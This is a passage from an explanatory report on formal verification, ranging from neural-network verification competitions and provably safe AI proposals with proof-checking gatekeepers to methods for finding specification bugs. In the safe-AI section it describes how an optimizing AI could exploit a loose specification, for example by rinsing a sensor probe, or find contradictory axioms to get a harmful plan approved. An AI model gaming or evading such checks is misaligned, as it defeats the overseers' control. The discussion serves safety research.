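| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox is a special case because it only samples inputs and its developer describes its confirmations as unsound. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had no wrong results in either count. It confirmed 1,493 properties and refuted 1,082.

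The organizers introduced the tolerance because they had seen the same counterexample violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, a problem they hadn't noticed in earlier years. In the second count, each tool's additional errors match the drop in its accepted confirmations, so tools had confirmed properties for which another tool had a counterexample, or something within a millionth of one. Whether those confirmations are wrong depends on whose rounding one accepts. That choice also made NNV and nnenum swap fifth and sixth place.

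Kaulen and colleagues left this question to later competitions, the next of which was due in Lisbon in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*). They eventually want to require every confirmation to come with a proof that a simpler program could check. That would give these tools something like the kernel of a proof assistant, but it wouldn't settle the rounding question, because the proof would still have to specify which arithmetic it describes.

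### What pixel distance leaves out

Even with perfect arithmetic, the property is only a stand-in for what people want, which is for the network to give the same answer for images that look the same. The property replaces "look the same" with "no pixel changes by more than ε" because a verifier can handle that condition.

Suppose a proof shows that a network gives the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most ε. This property leaves out some changes that shouldn't affect the label. If a camera moves slightly, so that a black door against a white wall shifts by one pixel, the pixels along the edge change from 1 to 0. This is the largest possible change in a pixel, although the two pictures look the same. Slightly brightening a photograph can also change pixels by more than ε, and so can rain or a shadow. Increasing ε doesn't solve the problem.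 At ε = 0.5, every image can turn into the same uniform gray, because no value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. The property then can't hold for both an image labeled "cat" and one labeled "dog", since the gray image would need both labels.

Within its limits, the property still covers far more images than tests could. One competition problem uses color images with 3,072 values and ε = 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. If each value can go down one step, stay the same or go up one step, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² possible images, more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵.

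The choice of t can also introduce a small error. Zombori and colleagues use the true label of x, as in the property above, but Jia and Rinard use the network's own answer for x. Under the second definition, a network that answers "cat" for every image is perfectly robust. It meets the specification without doing the task, as does `lose_all`, the sorting function that always returns an empty list. The first definition excludes this network but works only for labelled images, so it can't be applied to new photographs the network receives in use. Proofs for the regions around a few hundred test images also don't cover images far from all of them.

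Object detectors draw boxes around the things they recognize. The competition's version of the property requires only that at least one box still identify the original object after the image changes. A detector could satisfy it while also reporting ten pedestrians who weren't there, and an automatic brake connected to that detector might stop the car on an empty road.

### How far the methods reach

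Researchers have written properties that come closer to what people care about, and the competition includes several of them:

| Problem set | Parameters | What has to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules for aircraft collision warnings, over ranges of five flight measurements |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Rephrasing a sentence doesn't change how a filter classifies it |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same when the camera moves or turns very slightly |
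| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when each value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 values change |

Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training. A problem's inclusion doesn't mean that the tools solved it in the time allowed.

ACAS Xu has the clearest specification because its inputs describe the aircraft's situation directly, so it doesn't need a stand-in for human vision. The camera movements in MetaRoom are also more meaningful than pixel distance, but they are tiny. The report's examples are 0.01 millimeters and 0.00025 degrees.

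The text problem shows how a richer property adds assumptions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generate rephrasings of a sentence, find the smallest box that contains the resulting points, and use the verifier to prove that a small second network classifies everything in the box the same way. The proof doesn't cover the language model or any rephrasing that falls outside the box. Another problem set uses a generating network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. The proof covers only the slants that this network can produce, which may differ from those in real handwriting.

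A different approach is to specify the whole system instead of the network. "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is much easier to write down than "the camera recognizes pedestrians". Sasaki et al. (2026) describe a separate competition for such closed-loop systems, in which the network's output affects its next input, as when a steering decision changes what the camera sees. The verifier has to follow the limits through many rounds, and they tend to widen each time. It also needs models of the car, the road and the sensors, and any of these models may be wrong.

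Network size still severely limits verification. The vision transformers in the table have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification possible. Large language models have billions of parameters. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* applies CORA, one of the competition's tools, to language models. It defines the general task as proving that no input in a given set leads to an output in a set of unsafe outputs. Both sets consist of lists of numbers. For a digit classifier, the unsafe outputs are those in which a wrong digit has the highest score, but for a system that writes text, somebody would have to specify which lists of numbers amount to harmful advice. Proposals to prove advanced AI safe depend on such a specification.

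## What would a proof that an AI system is safe have to assume?

Some researchers propose that advanced AI systems should act only when a proof shows that the result will be safe. This goes far beyond proving that a classifier tolerates small changes to a picture. Like any other proof, a proof of safety depends on its assumptions, but its model has to include the part of the world that the AI can affect, and its specification has to describe harm.

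### Proofs as permits

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that machines do dangerous work only when it comes with a proof of safety. Chips would run only software that carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Drones, laboratory machines and chip factories would also check a proof before acting. In their main example, terrorists use an AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make the DNA and spread the virus by drone. The plot could fail at any stage, because the design program, the chips, the DNA machine and the drone would each require a proof of safety.

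Under this plan, people keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. AI writes the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker, which can be as short as about 300 lines for a system called MetaMath. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the programs carrying proofs won't be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

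Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. A "guaranteed safe" AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
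- a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof that harm never occurs in the model, or only an upper limit on its probability. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The paper grades each component on a scale, with examples like these:

| Component | Near the bottom | In between | At the top |
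|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of human judges | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated search for failures | A proof short enough for people to read |

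A verifier can check an AI's plans one at a time and block any that lack a proof. Researchers call this arrangement a gatekeeper, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the network that produced the plans.

### What became of the British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. Under its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that powerful AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that such AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

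ARIA has since cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI and moved the money to tools that help any AI write models and proofs. In the May 2026 version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, its new director, Nora Ammann, explains that AI progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that recent progress had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Anyone who can run such a model privately can leave out the gatekeeper.

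ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes, although existing projects will run to completion. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million for each team that builds defenses and £2–3 million for a team that attacks them. Applications closed on 1 July, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

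The emphasis has moved from proving that an AI is safe to using AI to prove that other systems are correct. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of progress and the prospects for agreement, so it doesn't show that the original goal was impossible. But the new focus also avoids the original goal's hardest requirement, a formal definition of harm in an open-ended setting. Ammann points out that as verification grows, people rely more on the specifications and assumptions, which they still have to examine carefully.

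### A plan proved harmless

Suppose an AI adds chlorine to a town's water tank, and a gatekeeper allows only plans that come with a proof that they are harmless. Let c be the concentration in milligrams per litre and d the amount by which each hourly dose raises it. The engineers write down:

```
world:     each hour, c becomes 0.8 * c + d    (the tank loses 20%)
sensor:    the true c is within 0.2 of the reading
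harmless:  c <= 4 at every hour
```

The sensor reads 2.0, and the AI proposes d = 0.7 every hour. The proof is by induction. At the start, c is at most 2.2, which is less than 3.5. If c is at most 3.5 in one hour, it is at most 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.7 = 3.5 in the next. So c never exceeds 3.5, and the gatekeeper approves the plan.

Suppose that in cold weather the tank loses only 15% of its chlorine each hour. The proof is still valid, but the concentration climbs toward 0.7 / 0.15, or about 4.7, and passes the limit after nine hours. The gatekeeper can't prevent this because it checks the proof against the written assumptions, not the tank.

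Other small changes have similar effects:

| What the proof assumes | Slight change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is accurate to within 0.2 | Deposits on the probe make it read 2.0 when the true value is 4.5 | The plan keeps adding chlorine to water already over the limit |
| The pump delivers the planned dose | It delivers 20% more | The concentration climbs toward 4.2 |
| The water is fully mixed | Chlorine collects near one outlet | The average stays below 4, but some houses get more |
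| Only too much chlorine is harmful | Too little is harmful as well | A plan to add none has a proof, and bacteria grow |

The engineers can fix the last mistake by also requiring c to stay above some minimum. But they must then decide whether other things count as harm, such as a burst pipe, a higher water bill or a poisoned river downstream.

Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Here too, somebody has to define "doing nothing". If it means switching off the pump, the AI's plan is compared with leaving the water untreated, and even a poor plan may look harmless. If it means keeping the pump on its old timer, the AI has to meet a much higher standard.

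The tank is an easy case because one number describes most of what matters. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

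### What a search does to a small error

The plan with d = 0.7 had some margin, because it would have stayed within the limit as long as the tank lost at least 17.5% of its chlorine each hour. But suppose the AI's task is to kill as many bacteria as possible. More chlorine kills more bacteria, so the AI looks for the largest dose it can prove harmless. That dose is 0.8, which lets the concentration climb to the limit of 4. Optimizing the dose has removed the margin, so if the tank loses even slightly less than 20% each hour, the water eventually exceeds the limit.

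Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when a strong optimizer works against it. Suppose the engineers had required the *reading*, rather than the concentration, to stay below 4. A plan that rinses the probe with fresh water before each reading could then be proved to meet the specification at any dose. The AI could choose this plan because it scores well, without any wish to deceive.

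A contradiction in the axioms is worse. The gatekeeper's rule is:

```
allow a plan if the checker accepts some proof that the plan is harmless
```

Suppose there is also a maintenance rule that the tank loses no chlorine while its outlet is closed, and the outlet is closed between two and three in the morning. Under the general rule, the tank loses 20% of its chlorine every hour. The concentration at three o'clock must therefore be both c + d and 0.8c + d, which is possible only if c, the concentration at two o'clock, was 0. But the earlier doses guarantee that c was more than 0, so the rules contradict each other. By the principle of explosion, every plan now has a proof that it is harmless, even a plan to empty the whole chlorine store into the tank, whereas the wrong loss rate let through only plans that were somewhat too strong.

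Engineers could work with these axioms for years without noticing the error. They mostly try to prove the safety of plans they already expect to be harmless, and such plans usually have ordinary proofs. Dafny's contradictory axioms about sequences survived for more than a year in this way. But if an AI tries to get a harmful plan approved, no legitimate proof exists, so its search can succeed only by finding a fault.

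Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of running into the contradiction. Engineers who make 1,000 attempts have about a 0.1% chance of finding it, while an AI that makes ten million attempts has a more than 99.99% chance. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts aren't independent. But a gatekeeper that has been reliable with human users may fail with a capable AI.

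Tegmark and Omohundro warn that a malicious AI will exploit any flaw in a system that lacks a proof. The axioms of a safety proof are unproved, so the warning applies to them too. Defenders can search the axioms for contradictions before they switch the system on. This helps most if their search is at least as thorough as the AI's later search.

### An AI that has to trust its successor

Even with sound axioms, a gatekeeper faces another difficulty when the plan is to build a new AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called it the "Löbian obstacle" in 2013.

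Let T be the system of axioms and rules in which an AI proves that its actions are safe. Suppose the AI is going to hand its work to a faster successor that also acts only on proofs in T. The first AI can study the successor's code and prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe. The first AI still has to infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe".

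Löb's theorem blocks this step. It states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".
2. Add "not P" to the axioms of T. The enlarged system can then prove that T doesn't prove P.
3. If T doesn't prove P, adding "not P" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged system can prove this too, so it proves its own consistency.
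4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. Adding "not P" to T therefore causes a contradiction, which means that T proves P.

Suppose T could prove that every action with a safety proof in T is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then also prove that emptying the chlorine store into the tank is safe. Since that action is unsafe, a sound T can't prove the general statement. The first AI can still approve actions that it has proved safe itself, but then the successor saves it little work.

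One workaround is to give the successor weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation could then prove less than the one before.

A fixed checker avoids most of the problem. If the same checker will examine every plan the successor makes, the first AI only has to prove that the successor can't act without the checker's approval. T can prove this because it is a fact about code and wiring. The belief that proofs in T are reliable comes from the people who chose T. Löb's theorem is therefore a serious obstacle only if an AI may replace the checker or must vouch for a successor that will act without one.

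### Can a world model be good enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about starting conditions. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 after engineers had used formal verification on part of the landing system's design. Verification could rule out certain design errors, but it didn't prove that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

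*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a related argument from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. This objection is weaker than Dickson's. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are very accurate under the conditions in which today's AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. The water tank proof failed because of a wrong loss rate, not unknown physics.

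Missing data are harder to deal with. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't tell us whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on the state of human cells. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority but says they remain challenging to construct.

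One reply is to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least

**(1 − ε)ⁿ**

For 1,000 steps, the formula gives only about 37% with ε = 0.001, but 99.9% with ε = 0.000001. It is useful only if somebody can justify the value of ε, and measurements from ordinary operation may not be enough. A search selects plans that look good in the model, and some of them look good because the model is wrong.

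Conservative models reduce this danger. The engineers could assume only that the tank loses between 10% and 25% of its chlorine each hour. The new proof would cover the cold weather, but the largest dose that can be proven safe would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, because in the worst case the tank loses only 10%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people in a similar way, by listing the things they might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. But if the list includes a pedestrian stepping in front of a car without warning, it may be impossible to prove that any moving car is safe.

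Proponents of safety proofs also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then world models accurate enough for such a proof must be possible. But the AI's model may be hidden in its weights, where nobody can audit it. Carrying out an attack also requires an accurate model of only one route to harm, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route.

Their most general reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, responds that somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He maintains a widely used software-testing library and says he likes formal verification, but he would rather developers ask directly what could go wrong and why. Formalization adds a check that none of the listed dangers can occur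 in the model. This check is very useful for a chip, whose designers know its rules, but much less useful for a society.

### Is an unproved system necessarily unsafe?

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call provable safety the only path to controllable AI. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems), which establishes that if a statement is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. So if a system has no safety proof, some structure satisfies the axioms but violates the safety property. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that there must be a way to violate the property, and that a powerful AI may well find it.

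The theorem is correct, but this structure may not be the real system. Suppose the chlorine store is too small to raise the concentration above 3, but the engineers forgot to include this in the axioms. Because the axioms then allow a structure with an unlimited store, a plan with large doses can't be proved safe, even though the real water can't exceed the limit.

The argument works better for a computer program whose axioms describe every possible state. If such a program has no safety proof, it can reach an unsafe state. This supports proofs for chips and software, but it doesn't show that every safe system in the outside world must have a safety proof.

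### Narrow properties

The dispute over DNA machines shows how much depends on the choice of specification. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that would verify that the risk of harmful uses of a DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson points out that in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations modeled 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, while the human body has about 36 trillion cells.

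These objections are convincing against a proof that a new sequence is harmless. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a more modest goal, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. It could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences. A safer version would make only sequences that a panel of biologists had approved. If somebody changed one letter of a forbidden sequence, an exact comparison would find no match and the first machine would make it. The second would refuse it unless the panel had approved it. Neither proof includes any biology, so the guarantee depends on the people who compile the list.

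Narrow properties can also leave out more than they seem to. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but an AI that talks an employee into revealing a password would not violate that specification. They also repeat the story that the code preventing an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A lock that opened only for the correct code would have met its specification during those years.

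### Can a finite specification define harm?

Some critics doubt that any finite specification can capture harm. They are probably right if they mean that no text of reasonable length will match human judgment in every case, because people disagree about some cases and new technology keeps producing situations that nobody considered.

A safety proof can replace an exact definition of harm with a condition that excludes the harmful plans, even if it also excludes many harmless ones. Dalrymple and colleagues call such conditions conservative. For example, if an AI may only choose between two water schedules approved by engineers, its specification is finite and can be written without defining harm. The engineers could still be wrong about the schedules, but they can examine two schedules far more thoroughly than every plan an AI might invent.

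The useful question is therefore how much a system can still do under a condition strict enough to be safe. A water pump may still do nearly everything its owners want, but such a condition might exclude most of what people use a general assistant for. The AI also can't always fall back on doing nothing, because that is sometimes harmful too, as the plan to add no chlorine shows.

### Would anyone choose the verified system?

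Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the weights of even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, are far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Gatekeepers avoid this objection because they check the plan, not the network. Tegmark and Omohundro also accept that networks are too messy to verify, and propose replacing them with verified code. They don't expect the code to be less capable, because they think the advantage of neural networks lies in learning, not in running what they have learned.

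Hatfield-Dodds doubts that handwritten or extracted code can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. An example in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* supports his doubt. A physicist can usually program a rocket-steering method she has discovered, but not the exact image processing she uses to recognize her mother. The report therefore describes turning learned knowledge into verified code as a form of capability reduction.

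He is also skeptical of plans to keep AI as a tool that only answers questions, because someone can make the tool work as an agent by asking it in a loop for the best next action, expressed as commands for a robot. A gatekeeper built into the robot could still stop it, but only if robots without gatekeepers were unavailable. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this and call for global standards that all powerful hardware must meet. ARIA now considers timely agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

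Events since 2023 have settled the dispute over whether AI can automate verification largely in the proponents' favor. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that year that AI couldn't yet verify code automatically at the level they needed, but they expected rapid progress, and by 2026 Claude had proved security properties of 123 libraries. Automating proofs doesn't determine how much chlorine a tank loses in winter or what counts as harm. The two sides still disagree about whether assumptions on these points that are cautious enough to be true would leave an AI that people want to use.

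## How do practitioners find errors in specifications and axioms?

A finished proof doesn't show whether its premises are faulty, so engineers have to check them separately. Most methods run the verifier on a case where the engineers already know the right answer. For example, if the verifier proves "false" or accepts a program that contains a deliberate bug, something is wrong with the premises.

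### Asking for a proof of "false"

CertiK's *The Move Prover* describes how the company, which audits blockchain software, came across such a fault. Its engineers were checking a program that creates a new currency. The function `init` should leave its owner with permission to issue more coins, and the Move Prover, a verifier for the programming language Move, confirmed that it did. To test the specification, the engineers changed one line so that the function destroyed the permission:

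```
move_to(account, CapStore { mint_cap });    // original: stores the permission
coin::destroy_mint_cap(mint_cap);           // planted bug: destroys it
```

The prover accepted the broken version too. It even accepted the postcondition "false", which no completed run can satisfy.

Two optional settings helped to explain this. One makes the prover check for assumptions that can't all be true, and the other makes it treat a function that always aborts as an inconsistency. The prover warned about an inconsistent assumption when both settings were on, but reported nothing when only the first was on.

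The cause was a placeholder in the specification of a library that the program used. Because of a limitation in the prover, the library's specification fixed the address of every currency's owner at 0x0. The function `init` requires the account's address to be 0x1234, and the library aborts if that address differs from the currency owner's. In the model, the two addresses always differed, so every run aborted before reaching the postcondition. The placeholder was false but didn't contradict itself, so the first setting alone couldn't detect it.

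The simplest repair was to delete the claim about 0x0 and let the model return any address. The proof then has to cover addresses that never occur in practice, which makes it harder but causes no other problems. The library's developers later specified the real address. CertiK now uses both settings routinely but warns that they still miss some inconsistencies.

Several verifiers automate this kind of check with smoke testing, which inserts `assert false` at many points in a program. Certora adds it to the end of each rule. The proof should fail, which shows that some run can reach that point. If it succeeds, either the assumptions conflict or the program never reaches that point, which may be harmless. Tomb and Joshi tried smoke testing on a Dafny project with about 11,000 proof goals and got 2,897 warnings, too many for developers to sort through.

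Dafny uses its completed proofs to warn about contradictory assumptions. Its solver proves a goal by showing that the assumptions conflict with the goal's negation, and it can also return an "unsatisfiable core", a subset of these statements that already conflict. Suppose the assumptions are x > 2, x < 1 and y > 0, and the goal is y > 5. The first two assumptions conflict by themselves, so the core needn't include the negated goal. The solver would accept any goal under these assumptions, so Dafny issues a warning.

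On the same project, this method produced 78 warnings of all kinds and needed less than a third of the solver work. But Dafny's developers (2023) point out that a core may include statements the contradiction doesn't need. If the goal is one of them, Dafny gives no warning. The analysis can also make unstable proofs fail, and on that project failures rose from 3 to 15.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

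Even if a verifier can't prove "false", the axioms may still contradict each other. The solver may run out of time or never combine the right axioms, which is how Dafny's contradictory axioms about sequences went undetected for more than a year. More computing time helps, but no program can decide for every set of axioms whether it contains a contradiction.

An example that satisfies all the assumptions proves that they don't contradict each other. One permitted input is enough for a precondition, but axioms about a function require a function that obeys them for every input, as with the corrected axiom about `pred`.

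Checking the example by hand or by running it is safer than using the verifier under suspicion, because a verifier with contradictory background axioms can "prove" that any example satisfies the assumptions.

The example must also cover everything the proof relies on. The placeholder in the currency library was satisfiable on its own, since a currency could have the owner 0x0. Only an attempt to find a complete, successful run of `init` would have exposed the conflict. An example also doesn't show that the assumptions hold often enough to be useful. The precondition "the list is empty" can be satisfied, but a sorting function verified under it may fail on every non-empty list.

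Engineers can run some checks before they have a system. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* mentions three that were already in use:

- Satisfiability: some behavior meets the specification.
- Non-validity: some behavior violates it.
- Realizability: some system can meet it whatever its surroundings do.

A specification can pass the first two checks and fail the third. For example, a rule might require an arbiter to issue a grant exactly one step before each request. Some runs might satisfy this rule by chance, but no arbiter can guarantee it, because each grant would depend on a future request. Certora applies a check similar to the second to individual assertions. It reports any assertion that remains true when all the conditions around it are removed, such as the assertion that the square of a number is at least 0. None of these checks can detect a requirement that is sensible but incomplete.

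### Changing the code or the specification

CertiK found its problem by changing correct code and expecting the proof to fail. Researchers call such a change a mutation. If the proof still passes, the specification doesn't cover the part that changed. This method checks coverage, whereas a vacuity check changes the specification and tests whether the system satisfies a stricter version.

In her survey *Sanity checks in formal verification* (2006), Orna Kupferman argues that these two checks are essentially the same, because both repeat the verification with a modified input. For the arbiter that never receives a request, the proof still passes if an engineer replaces the promised grant with "false" in the specification or cuts the grant wire in the circuit, and either result is evidence that requests are missing. Researchers can therefore adapt methods developed for one check to the other.

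The two checks can still reveal different errors. Suppose requests do arrive, but the engineers forgot to require that the arbiter never serve two devices at once. Replacing the promised grant with "false" now makes the proof fail, as it should, so the vacuity check misses the omission. If the engineers instead change the circuit to grant every request immediately, even when two arrive together, the proof still passes, which reveals the omission.

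Repeating the proof for every possible change is slow. Dafny gets some of the same information from unsatisfiable cores, by listing the program statements that a proof didn't use. For the binary search without a postcondition, this list includes the return statements. But a statement counts as covered if any change to it could break the proof. For example, a specification that requires only that a sorting function's output be in order allows the function to lose elements, but most of the code still counts as covered because it affects the order.

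### Ten specification bugs in six verified systems

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec*, combined three techniques in a framework for testing Dafny specifications.

The first is an automatic sanity checker, which doesn't need a proof or even a finished program. It checks which inputs and outputs the postconditions mention. It raises a high-severity flag if no postcondition depends on any input or if none restricts the output, a medium-severity flag if the postconditions restrict only part of the output, and a low-severity flag if they depend on only part of the input.

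The second method uses small proofs about particular inputs and outputs, called spec-testing proofs. An engineer picks an output that should be wrong and tries to prove that the specification rejects it, or picks a correct one and tries to prove that the specification accepts it. A failed attempt is inconclusive because the verifier may only need more help, so the engineer then tries to prove the opposite. If that succeeds, the specification disagrees with the engineer's expectation. The researchers wrote 70 of these proofs for their own small specifications, and only 21 needed help, on average 1.7 extra lines.

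The third technique is to mutate the specification, with a tool that changes one operator or variable at a time, for example `<=` to `<`. The tool discards changes that make a requirement weaker or equivalent, since the old proof would pass anyway, and changes that make the specification vacuous. It then reruns the whole proof with each remaining version. If the proof passes, the program does something stricter than its specification requires, and an engineer has to decide whether the difference matters.

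The researchers applied the framework to six open-source verified systems and found specification bugs in all of them:

| System | Specification bugs | Technique that gave the first hint |
|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a solver for logical formulas | 2 | Sanity checker |
| Eth2.0, a specification of the Ethereum blockchain | 1 | Sanity checker |
| AWS Encryption SDK for Dafny | 2 | Sanity checker |
| QBFT, a protocol for agreement among blockchain servers | 3 | Spec-testing proofs |
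| Distributed Validator, a protocol for running an Ethereum validator on several servers | 1 | Mutation |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | Mutation |

The systems' developers confirmed all ten, although daisy-nfsd's developers already knew about theirs. The five programs whose specifications the sanity checker flagged appeared to be correct, but those specifications would also have accepted incorrect programs. In the encryption library, an encryption function that turned every message into a single zero byte would have passed. A file server that always returned an error would have met part of daisy-nfsd's specification.

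The bugs in QBFT were harder to see because they offset one another. The protocol should work even if some servers are dishonest, so its specification includes a model of what a dishonest server can do. The model made the attacker too weak by stopping such a server from forwarding some signed data it had received, but it also let the server use honest servers' signatures that it had never received. A third mistake left the function that creates new blocks almost unrestricted. When the researchers corrected only the first mistake, the safety proof, which had previously passed, failed, and they constructed a concrete violation.

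Mutation left 61 altered specifications for people to examine, and Goldweber and colleagues classify 13 of these as false alarms. This understates the false-alarm rate for real systems, which was 13 out of 25, because the other 36 specifications came from small examples with known faults. Eleven of the false alarms only weakened the attacker in QBFT, and a system that is safe against a strong attacker is also safe against a weaker one. Even so, these eleven made the researchers wonder whether the attacker was already too weak, which led them to the spec-testing proofs that found the three bugs.

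Finding the daisy-nfsd bug took one or two hours, including the time to understand the system. For the two protocols, each set of mutations took between 80 minutes and just over three hours on a cluster of 21 servers, and writing the spec-testing proofs took up to several days. Nobody knows how many specification bugs the six systems contained, so the study can't show what share of them IronSpec finds.

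### Comparing a specification with the real program

A specification can be a program that engineers run. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon does this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. The team wrote a simple model of Cedar in Lean and a fast version for customers in Rust. The model has 1,673 lines and the corresponding Rust code has 15,693, partly because the model leaves out optimizations, error messages and a parser.

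The team proved that the Lean model has properties any reader of the rules would expect. For example, a request fails if any applicable rule forbids it, and the order of the rules makes no difference. If the model had contained a mistake about forbidden requests, the first proof would have failed. Such proofs can only expose mistakes that contradict a property somebody thought to state.

The team checks the product against the model by differential testing, in which it runs both on millions of random requests, data sets and rules and compares the answers. When the answers differ, the error may be in the Rust code, the model or both. In one case, the Rust code accepted base 8 numbers in IP addresses and the model didn't. In another, the model wrongly rejected the abbreviation `::` in IPv6 addresses. The two also disagreed about the length of a string, because one counted bytes and the other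 counted characters. The developers concluded that users would find the string-length feature confusing too, and removed it.

Random tests found 21 bugs, ten by comparing the two versions and 11 by checking properties of the Rust code directly, such as that printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule. The team also uses random tests to look for counterexamples before it attempts a proof. Cedar's validator is supposed to accept only rules that can't cause a type error, such as comparing a user with a number. Tests found three bugs that violated this property before anyone had finished proving it for the model. A failed test gives the developer a concrete input to examine, whereas a proof can get stuck even if the property is true.

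Attempting the proofs exposed four more bugs. One made the validator run forever on certain rare inputs, and the tests had almost no chance of finding it. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their tests missed, including this one. Some occurred only with malformed rules, which the test generator couldn't produce, and others were in functions that the tests never called. Comparing the two versions also can't reveal a misunderstanding that the developers wrote into both.

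Random tests can be trivial in much the same way as vacuous proofs. In one typical run, the tests executed every line of the code, but 35.5% of the conditions in the generated rules were just "true" or "false" and so tested very little. A new generator reduced the share to 9.7%. When a specification is itself a program, Ball and Kupferman propose in *Vacuity in Testing* to check that the tests execute all its branches. For example, if a program that checks sorted lists has a separate branch for repeated numbers, this check reveals that tests without repeats never reach it.

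### Three checks on the sorting function

Suppose the specification of the sorting function requires only that the output be in order:

```
Definition spec (l out : list nat) := sorted out.
```

Trying to prove "false" with the verifier doesn't expose the omission. The assumptions are consistent, and the correct sorting function meets the specification, so there is no contradiction to find.

Mutation may expose the missing requirement, depending on whether the tool changes the specification or the code. If it changes `<=` to `<` in the definition of `sorted`, the correct program fails on `[1; 1]`. If it changes `<=` to `=`, the program fails on `[1; 2]`. In both cases the proof fails as expected, so the omission stays hidden. When Goldweber and colleagues mutated a faulty sorting specification for a correct program, no altered version survived. They attribute this to extra conditions in the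 program's loops, but changing one symbol couldn't have added the missing requirement anyway. Mutating the code works better. If `sort` calls `sort rest` where it should call `insert y (sort rest)`, it always returns the empty list, like `lose_all`. The proof still passes, which exposes the omission.

A test on a concrete input and output also exposes it. One of IronSpec's examples uses the input `[42; 1; 500]` and the output `[42; 500]`, which has lost the 1. In Rocq, the test looks like this:

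```
Example rejects_loss : ~ spec [42; 1; 500] [42; 500].   (* can't be proved *)
Example accepts_loss :   spec [42; 1; 500] [42; 500].   (* can be proved *)
```

The symbol `~` means "not". The author expects to prove the first statement, but the second is true, so the specification accepts a list with a missing number.

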